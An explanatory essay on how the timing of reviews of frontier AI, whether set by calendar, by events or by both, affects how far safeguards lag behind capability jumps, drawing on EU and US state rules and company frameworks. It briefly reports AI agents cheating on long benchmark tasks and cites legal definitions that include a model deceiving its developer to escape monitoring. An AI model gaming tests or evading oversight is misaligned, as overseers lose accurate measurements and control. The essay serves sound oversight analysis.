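# Scheduled and event-triggered review of frontier AI, and how far oversight lags behind jumps in capability

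## Background: what a review does and what it means for one to be late

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence relies largely on reviews. In a review, somebody examines an AI system, the company that builds it or the rules that apply to both, and decides whether the current safeguards are still adequate. Many AI rules require reviews at fixed intervals, such as every year or every six months, but AI capability rises less evenly. If a large improvement arrives soon after one review, the safeguards may stay matched to weaker systems until the next. How long that mismatch lasts depends on how the review date is set and how quickly anyone acts afterwards.

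### Who reviews what

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A model can therefore lose frontier status without changing, because the state of the art advances. Some rules instead use a training-compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This test is convenient because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

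A review may examine the model itself, usually through a capability evaluation, which is a systematic test of what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have run such tests before release and, as Brundage and colleagues report, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

A review may instead examine the developer's safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a framework as a set of protocols stating which safeguards a developer will adopt when its systems reach given thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The reviewer checks whether the thresholds are still set at the right levels and whether the safeguards would still work. In industries that license their operators, a review can also cover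 the licence. For example, an aviation company that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. A legislature or agency can also review the rule itself, and might lower a compute threshold once smaller models can do what only large ones could before.

The reviewer may be the developer, an outside auditor or a government body. The developer knows most about its own systems but also has the most to lose from a finding that delays a launch. An outsider has less of a conflict of interest but often sees too little. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review, by insiders or an independent third party, of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers' auditors to be independent, to have deep access to non-public information, and to examine the whole company as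 well as its models.

An audit can be out of date even when it is recent. An evaluation measures the model as it is when the evaluation is run, but a company may pass an audit by meeting standards written for the models of two years ago.

### Three ways to choose the date

A calendar-triggered review takes place on a date fixed in advance, whatever has happened since the last one. An annual car inspection, for example, is due however far the car has been driven. The time between one scheduled review and the next is the review interval, written T.

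An event-triggered review starts when a trigger occurs, which is either a stated event or a measured quantity crossing a threshold. Car makers, for example, recall a model whenever a fault comes to light. The weakness of this method is that the fault must first show itself, sometimes by hurting someone. For AI, the trigger might be a new release, a serious incident or a test score above a set level, though a test-score trigger works only if somebody keeps measuring.

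A random review comes on a date the reviewed party cannot predict. A health inspector who visits a restaurant unannounced sees the kitchen as it usually is, and the owner has a reason to keep it clean every day.

Rules can combine these methods. Many car manuals call for a service every 10,000 miles or every twelve months, whichever comes first, so a car that hasn't reached the mileage trigger is still due for a service after a year.

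Brundage and colleagues propose choosing a review method based on how quickly the thing under review changes. They suggest annual or semiannual assessment for governance and safety culture, event-based reviews for training runs, releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for what changes fastest, such as the behaviour of a model that outside software calls continuously. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also concede that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in capability should trigger a new certification, which is a difficulty for any event-based scheme.

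### Measuring how late a review is

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the usual change over the same time. Governance lag is the time from such a jump until safeguards or rules have changed to take account of it, or until reviewers conclude that the existing safeguards suffice. The lag consists of waiting time, which runs from the jump to the start of the first review that covers it, and processing time, which is the time needed to complete that review and act on its findings.

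Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, uses the same term for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu counts the lag from a measurable change in deployment to a substantive response. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as a response, which seems right. Opening a formal regulatory review does count, and here the two definitions differ, because opening a review ends the waiting time but does not yet make anyone safer. Liu also separates out an "observational lag", the time before a change becomes reliably visible. Under an event-triggered rule, that delay makes up much of the waiting time, because a review cannot start until someone notices the trigger.

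Months alone do not show how far behind the safeguards are. The capability gap is the difference between present capability and capability at the last review. Where some quantity measures capability on a scale with a true zero, the gap is best expressed in doublings:

gap = log₂ (capability now ÷ capability at the last review)

Task length is one such quantity. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is more than a threefold increase, or just over one and a half doublings. A developer whose last review was then a year old had a gap of about that size on this measure. Percentage scores on a test are harder to express in doublings, since a score of 60 per cent cannot double.

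The third measure, cumulative exposure, is the capability gap added up over the time it lasts. Its unit is the doubling-month, which is a gap of one doubling that lasts one month.

Suppose reviews start every 1 September, reviewers test the systems as they stand that day, and new safeguards take effect on 1 November. Capability is flat except for sudden jumps. On 1 March it jumps by two doublings, so systems that could handle one-hour tasks can now handle four-hour ones. The waiting time is six months and the processing time is two, so the governance lag is eight. The gap of two doublings stays open until the safeguards take effect, so the cumulative exposure is 2 × 8 = 16 doubling-months.

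If a smaller jump, of one doubling, follows on 1 October, the November safeguards won't reflect it, because the reviewers, though still at work, tested the September systems. The地 jump won't be reviewed until the following September.

| | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the jump | 1 March, year 1 | 1 October, year 1 |
| Start of the first review that covers it | 1 September, year 1 | 1 September, year 2 |
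| New safeguards in force | 1 November, year 1 | 1 November, year 2 |
| Waiting time | 6 months | 11 months |
| Processing time | 2 months | 2 months |
| Governance lag | 8 months | 13 months |
| Size of the jump | 2 doublings | 1 doubling |
| Cumulative exposure | 16 doubling-months | 13 doubling-months |

The second jump is half the size of the first but causes nearly as much exposure, only because of when it came. A trigger that fired on the day of the first jump would have cut its waiting time from six months to almost nothing, but processing would still have taken two months, giving a lag of two months and an exposure of four doubling-months. If the review and follow-up had taken a year, the same trigger would have shortened the lag only from eighteen months to twelve.

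The start of a lag is hard to observe. If a developer uses a new model internally before outsiders learn what it can do, a lag counted from the public release will be too short. A lag also does not necessarily cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the time needed to assess and respond to them. When the interval is shorter than the response time, responses fall behind, but the paper points out that this does not prove that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may happen to cover the change, or the developer may hold back deployment until a response is ready. Cumulative exposure measures capability that no completed review has covered. The danger depends on what that capability allows people, or the systems themselves, to do, and one doubling may matter far more than another.

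### The pacing problem

People complained that law trails technology long before frontier AI. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the legal scholar Gary Marchant called this the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than the institutions that are supposed to govern it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which it is possible to intervene early in a technology's development, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

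AI can advance faster than governments make rules for it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the gap between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was under 100 days, with the time American bills take to become law, which was 435 days in one of its cases. Most of the experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

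Governance lag is narrower than the pacing problem, which concerns lawmaking and would exist even if no law required a review. Governance lag can arise under an up-to-date law if the review it requires comes at the wrong time. Companies can shorten the lag without new legislation by holding their own audits earlier, and agencies can do so by using powers they already have.

This separation also limits the main objection to talk of law "keeping up". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that law should not try to keep up with technology at all. It says that statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench large firms and then become outdated because they are so cumbersome to revise, and that the general rules of tort, contract and fraud serve better. Even if this is right, we can still ask when a developer should re-test its models. The common law that Dickinson prefers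 is largely event-triggered, since a court takes up a question when somebody brings a case. The wait for a ruling therefore usually includes the time it takes for an injury to happen. That may be tolerable for defamation by chatbot, but much less so for a harm that no court could remedy afterwards.

### Regulatory lag, the delay that economists liked

Late review had defenders in the regulation of public utilities. When an electricity company has a local monopoly, a commission examines its costs and sets its prices. Regulatory lag is the time between one examination and the next. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag* explains that under a price cap, the commission fixes that time in advance, generally at three to five years. Under the older rate-of-return regulation, either side could ask for a hearing when profits looked too high or too low.

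The argument for delay is that it gives companies a reason to cut costs. *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow, 2014) compares two extremes. If the regulator continually resets the price to match actual costs, the company gains nothing by cutting them. If the price stays fixed, the company keeps every dollar it saves, although customers may pay too much in the meantime. A long interval between reviews moves a utility towards the second case. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom Joskow quotes in a later survey of American electricity regulation, wrote in 1971 that the lag should count "not as a deplorable imperfection of regulation but as a positive advantage". *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model* (Bailey and Coleman, 1971) gave the idea a formal basis. It models a monopoly whose profit may not exceed a set return on its capital, a limit that can tempt it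 to buy more capital than it needs. When the permitted return equals the cost of capital, lagged regulation in the model achieves both lowest-cost production and more output than an unregulated monopoly would supply, a combination that continuous regulation does not achieve.

*Explaining regulatory commission behavior in the electric utility industry* also lists models in which a longer lag does harm, by slowing the adoption of new technology or inducing waste. American regulators did not plan the lag for its benefits. Joskow calls it an "accidental" consequence of the system, and found that about a third of utilities went through no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972. Utilities themselves requested most reviews, typically when rising costs had reduced their earnings, so the regulated party largely decided when a review took place and chose times when it would help.

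The case for delay does not carry over easily to AI. A utility that goes unreviewed has a reason to produce more cheaply, which the public wants, and the harm from a late review is that customers' bills stay too high for a few years. An AI developer that goes unreviewed may gain from the new capability while other people bear much of the risk. Longer intervals between reviews still save money and free staff for other work, but Kahn's argument rested on the utility's incentive to cut its costs, not on savings in reviewing.

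### Why the economics of prices is relevant

Economists have studied the same timing question in how firms set prices, where they could collect a lot of data. After a firm sets a price, its costs and its customers' demand change. Changing the price takes time and money, so the firm leaves it alone for a while and it becomes outdated. Under a time-dependent rule, the firm resets its price at times unrelated to how wrong it has become, as happens with wage contracts that expire on staggered dates. Under a state-dependent rule, it resets the price once the error is large enough to be worth correcting. How long prices stay out of line after a sudden shock to the whole economy depends heavily on which rule firms follow.

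If safeguards take the place of the price and capability takes the place of costs, the two rules become calendar-triggered and event-triggered review. The analogy is weakest on who can see the error and who is harmed by it. A firm can usually see how far its own price has drifted, and it bears the loss itself. An AI regulator often has to learn from the developer how far safeguards have fallen behind capability, and the resulting harm may fall on neither of them.

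## What current AI rules tie to dates and what they tie to events

European and American rules for frontier AI usually tie model reviews to events, such as a model's release, and reviews of safety frameworks and of the law itself to dates. The main exception is the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets dates but also lists events that trigger an earlier review.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training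 has finished. Article 52 requires only one notice per model, even if the model later improves.

The Commission must also review the Act itself on fixed dates. Under Article 112, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended in July 2026, the Commission assesses once a year the list of AI practices that the Act bans and the list of uses that it treats as high-risk, such as filtering job applications. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new categories and whether supervision needs strengthening. A report on the whole Act is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. No event brings any of these reviews forward. Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary" in light of developments in technology, but it doesn't specify any event or measurement that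 would make a proposal necessary.

The yearly review doesn't cover the compute threshold for systemic risk, which determines which frontier models face the strictest duties. The Commission can change that threshold when it sees a need but isn't required to review it every year.

The European Commission's first report on the two lists was in the Council's document register by May 2026, twenty-one months after the Act entered into force. In July the EU amended the Act to simplify its implementation, three years before the first report on the whole Act was due, so legislators can evidently act ahead of a scheduled review. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies more time by postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

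### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it doesn't say how often. Developers can find guidance on timing in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

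The Code calls for two depths of testing. Under Measure 1.2, developers run the lighter tests, which are often automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses these points and must justify them in its safety framework, so it decides whether testing follows the calendar or events. The Code suggests defining the points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used when the model runs, or what the model can access. One company could test every month and another after each doubling of training compute, and both would comply if they adequately justified their choices.

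In a full assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. Under the Code, it must finish this before it puts the model on the market. It sets out the results in a Model Report, with its reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has supplied an interim version and the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The office therefore reads most of the report after the model is released.

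Measure 7.6 says when the developer must update that report, and here the Code uses a combined rule. The event part applies when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing at use;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
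- a serious incident or near miss, including one that involves another company's similar model;
- a finding that the original tests were less valid than the developer thought, or a much better way of testing.

The first example covers non-model gains, which are increases in capability without a new base model. The last covers cases where the developer has learned more about an unchanged model.

If the developer makes the change, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model on the market. The waiting time is zero or negative, because the review comes before the public can use the new capability. If the developer only discovers a change, the update is due under the Code "within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of it. The Code gives no number of days, and the developer may become aware of the capability long after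 it appeared.

Measure 7.6 sets a fixed schedule only for a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer must send the AI Office an updated report on these models at least every six months, with three exceptions. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if the model will stop being the developer's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already passed assessment. The first exception sensibly avoids repeating tests on unchanged models, but it weakens the fixed date as a backstop, because a developer that has failed to notice a gain in capability will think nothing has changed and may skip the update that would have revealed it.

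Measure 1.3 likewise requires the developer to assess its safety framework every 12 months from when it put the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that its staff aren't following it. These grounds include a model that "has developed or is likely to develop materially changed capabilities", so an actual or expected capability jump can trigger a review. The Code doesn't specify whether an early assessment restarts the 12 months.

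The assessment must also consider how the developer expects to build and release models over the next 12 months. In the framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. In the Model Report, it must describe how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. None of this triggers a review by itself, but it gives the AI Office some warning, so the office can have staff ready when, for example, a large training run is due to finish.

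Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. The European Commission's Code gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The count starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must then send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These deadlines ensure that the AI Office learns of incidents quickly, but the Code sets no deadline for changing safeguards and says only that developers should address incidents "as appropriate".

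### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for the other two state laws. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for this approach, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management while the state gathers evidence for later policy. This reliance on companies helps explain why the laws leave many timing decisions to developers.

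The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets most of SB 53's timing. A large developer must review its safety framework, and update it "as appropriate", at least once per year. No event requires an earlier review. The framework must describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but the word "any" seems to allow a developer to have none. It is also unclear whether "year" means a calendar year. If it does, a developer could review its framework in January 2027 and not again until December 2028, almost two years later.

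When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The clause doesn't limit how long the developer can take after a review to decide on a change. A developer could finish a review in March, debate what to change until October, and still comply by publishing in November.

Releasing a new frontier model triggers a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it makes the model available. A large developer's report must include its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. Releasing a "substantially modified" version of an existing model also requires a report. The developer decides which modifications count as substantial and must explain in its framework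 how it decides.

Internal use has a separate clause, since a company may rely on a model for months before releasing it. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies the office in writing. New York and Illinois have nearly the same clause, but there the state must agree to a different schedule. In all three states, the clause requires developers to summarise their assessments, but not to carry one out in any given quarter. The developer's framework must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. This is similar to an event trigger, but the developer sets the terms.

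According to the National Law Review, California gives a developer that discovers a critical safety incident 15 days to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The later New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. These laws define such an incident narrowly, as stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the last can happen before anyone has suffered injury or loss. A sudden jump in a model's ability to break into computer networks is not in itself an incident.

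New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, so the yearly framework review carries over unchanged. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The office must review the incident reports that developers submit, though the law sets no deadline. It can also write new reporting requirements. If the yearly review proved too slow, the office might be able to require an earlier report after a specified event, without waiting for the legislature.

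The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the clearest example of a review triggered only by the calendar. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks, reports and related duties, and to assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. No release, incident or test result brings the audit forward, and the law sets no limit on how long the audit may take. The audit mainly checks whether the company does what its framework promises, so an auditor might find full compliance with a framework whose thresholds had become outdated the month before.

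Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first yearly review the law requires may therefore not take place until late 2028.

The states also review their own rules on a fixed schedule. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that California's Department of Technology must review the legal definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027. This review covers the state's compute threshold, a subject the EU's yearly review does not cover. New York's office must issue an annual report with any recommended changes to the law from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from January 2029.

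The European Code and California's SB 53 can set very different deadlines for reviewing the same gain in capability. Suppose a company releases its best model on 1 March 2027, with its Model Report and a fresh review of its framework. On 1 June, outside programmers find a way to connect the model to better tools, so that it can complete tasks twice as long as before. Under the Code, the company must update its report within a reasonable time after learning of the gain. If it wrongly judges the gain too small to matter, the six-month update is still due on 1 September, unless an exception applies. Under SB 53, the gain probably requires no new transparency report, because the company has released neither a new model nor a modified one. The next review that the law clearly requires is the yearly review of the framework, due by 1 March 2028 if a year means twelve months. The company could therefore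 wait at most about three months under the Code and nine under SB 53, though a careful company would act sooner under both.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The main proposal of the year was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an attempt to turn the regime of New York, Illinois and California into federal law and add a product-safety system. Developers would have to disclose to a federal official how they reduce risk and any safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the frontier-model provisions as the most important part of the draft for many developers.

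The discussion draft is not binding, but if Congress copies the state laws closely, the yearly framework review would become the national standard, with nothing to trigger an earlier one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills and international rules up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law. A federal law might follow the same pattern, in which case companies' existing practices would shape how often it requires a review.

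### Licences that expire

An expiring licence is a strong form of calendar-triggered review, because a company that misses the review loses its permission to operate. No AI regime in force in the EU or these three states issues expiring licences for frontier models. If a developer misses the Code's six-month update, the Commission may question or fine it, but its model doesn't automatically leave the market.

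From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. This is the closest thing to an expiring licence among current AI rules. Illinois has the same rule with yearly renewal, while California has no such requirement.

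This is formally a combined rule with an expiry date, but it works more like a company register. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the New York State Senate's text does not require it to describe the model's capabilities or safety. A "material change" to the listed information forces an early renewal, so a new chief contact could trigger one, but a leap in the model's hacking ability would not. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, which is small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

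The EU AI Act provides for certificates that expire, but they are for particular high-risk uses of AI, such as some biometric systems. Under Article 44, a certificate from an approved inspection body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the developer can then apply for an extension based on a new assessment. The requirements that these certificates cover won't apply before December 2027. Four years would also be a very long time between reviews of a frontier model, given the current pace of AI.

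### Company frameworks

Companies set review rules for themselves before governments did, and the first ones were more precise than most of today's laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half as many operations, each operation counts double. The three-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which the compute measure could easily miss.

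The other two leading American developers wrote similar rules. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set the aim of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company to tests at every twofold increase in effective compute but set no time interval. OpenAI's trigger was therefore one doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's was two, and Google DeepMind's was about 2.6.

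Under steady growth in effective compute, these combined rules would have behaved almost exactly like calendar rules. If compute grows tenfold each year, it takes about seven months to grow fourfold and about nine to grow sixfold, so a three-month clause would come due two or three times before the compute trigger was met once. Compute would have to grow 256-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) to increase fourfold within three months. The compute trigger mattered when growth was uneven, for example when a company started a training run far larger than its last.

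None of the three kept its original rule. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval from three months to six. It said the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Quarterly reviews required by law are likely to create the same problem. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced this rule with Risk Reports on the company's models, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months. Its main public commitment on timing therefore moved from a rule that combined an event trigger with a fixed interval towards one based on the calendar.

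OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold trigger and instead tied testing to particular systems and changes. These include every frontier model it plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff use them, and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision removed both of its numbers. The company said it would evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The second commitment is an event trigger without a stated threshold, which leaves a lot to the judgement of the people applying it.

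These commitments are voluntary, and the companies have shown that they can rewrite them. SB 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to follow what they have published, and the Code requires its signatories to assess theirs at least every 12 months. But the main legal requirements for testing individual models still apply at release.

### How much oversight depends on the calendar alone

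The table sorts the main duties in the Act, the Code and the three state laws. Only the EU and California duties are in force in December 2026, except for California's yearly review of its definitions, which starts by January 2027. The New York and Illinois duties start in January 2027 unless the table gives a later year.

| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter model tests | Developer chooses dates or events | None | None | None |
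| Full assessment of a model, or report on it | Combined: at release, on material change, and every 6 months for top models | Event: release or substantial modification | Event: as California | Event: as California |
| Review of safety framework | Combined: 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds | Calendar: yearly | Calendar: yearly | Calendar: yearly, under a framework due from 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Calendar: 3 months, or developer's own schedule | Calendar: 3 months, or agreed schedule | Calendar: 3 months, or agreed schedule |
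| Yearly outside audit | None | None | None | Calendar: from 2028 |
| Incident report | Event: 2 to 15 days | Event: 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Event: 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | Event: 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent |
| Notification or registration | Event: 2 weeks | None | Combined: 2 years, or on a change | Combined: 1 year, or on a change |
| Officials' review of the rules | Calendar: every 1 to 4 years | Calendar: yearly, from 2027 | Calendar: yearly, from 2028 | Calendar: yearly, from 2029 |

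Of the 24 duties in the table, 11 are triggered only by dates, eight only by events and four by a combination, while the Code leaves the trigger for one to the developer. Every regime requires something when a developer releases a model and when a serious incident occurs, so none relies on the calendar alone. Oversight of the frameworks and laws that decide how models are handled roughly resembles an annual inspection, but oversight of the models themselves does not. In all three states, the timing of the framework review depends only on dates, as does that of every official review of the rules.

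Only two duties in the table set a latest date for a safety review and also require an earlier one when capability changes materially. Both are in the EU's voluntary Code. The other two combined rules are the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, which contain no safety information.

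## Capability jumps: what counts as one and how often they happen

A yearly review with no early trigger does little harm if capability grows at a pace reviewers can plan for, but more if capability sometimes jumps. AI progress has had at least one lasting speed-up since 2023. AI's hacking ability also rose unusually fast twice in 2026, though it is unclear from the tests whether those rises were one-off jumps or part of a new, faster trend.

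### Three patterns of growth

Under steady exponential growth, capability doubles at regular intervals, so reviewers can choose a fixed review interval short enough to keep the growth between reviews acceptable. After a rate change, capability doubles more quickly from then on, and reviewers need a permanently shorter interval. In a one-off step, capability rises suddenly and then resumes growing at its old rate. Reviewers can handle the step with one extra review and then return to the old schedule.

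Even steady growth is bumpy up close, because the frontier moves mainly when a developer finishes a new model. To tell whether a new model is a capability jump, we can measure how far it exceeds the usual trend. In doublings, the excess is:

excess = log₂(new level ÷ old level) − (months elapsed ÷ usual doubling time in months)

Suppose the length of task that AI can handle usually doubles every six months. If a new model doubles it after six months, the excess over the trend is 1 − 1 = 0 doublings. If the same model arrives after one month, the excess is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.8 doublings, which counts as a jump.

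The table below gives the longest task, in hours, that AI can handle under each pattern. All three columns start at one hour and double every six months until month 18. Just after month 18, the doubling time in the "rate change" column falls to three months, while capability in the "one-off step" column doubles overnight and then grows at the old rate.

| Month | Steady growth | Rate change | One-off step |
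|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 19 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| 24 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 36 | 64 | 512 | 128 |

Someone who measures once a year sees only months 0, 12, 24 and 36. At month 24 they find 32 hours where they expected 16, but they can't tell whether the cause was a step or a rate change, or when in the past year it happened. They have to wait until month 36 to find out which it was, and if it was a rate change, AI can by then handle tasks eight times as long as the old trend predicted.

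Someone who measures every month spots the step at month 19, but the rate change is much harder to see because that month's reading is only 12 per cent above the old trend. The gap grows by a sixth of a doubling each month, so if a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, no single reading can establish the change before month 24, when someone who measures yearly notices it too. Several high readings in a row would be convincing sooner, unless they share the same error, for instance because they come from the same set of tasks.

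### Task length: a fast trend up to the limit of the test

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a research non-profit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it, and uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. METR has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure is the time human experts need for such tasks, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

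In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (summarised in METR 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a current estimate of about 129 days, or a little over four months, for the period after 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

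The growth rate appears to have increased and then held steady. Some of the increase may come from the test, since METR has enlarged its task set and found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have meant ever-faster doubling.

METR's figures for early 2026 show no jump. METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Metavert lists its time horizon as about 12 hours. Two months of growth at the current rate would raise that to between 16 and 17 hours. In April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the longest time horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia.

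The test is least reliable at this point. METR warns that its current tasks can't give dependable measurements above 16 hours. It had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. AI agents also cheat on some long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes to be illegitimate. A model that could handle 60-hour tasks might therefore get much the same result as one that could handle 17-hour tasks, so a large jump could go unnoticed.

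METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and doesn't promise to cover every model. By October 2026, its list still had no time horizons for the newest frontier models, so the series ends before the autumn's hacking results, which are the most dramatic evidence of a jump.

### Indexes that combine many tests

An index avoids the ceiling of a single test by combining easy and hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of 37 tests into one score. To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted results that it had held back. Three of the four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of separate straight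 lines. (For METR's measure, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means steady doubling.)

Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's measure sped up by 40 per cent, a change Epoch AI dates to October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have gained 6 a year, according to Epoch AI.

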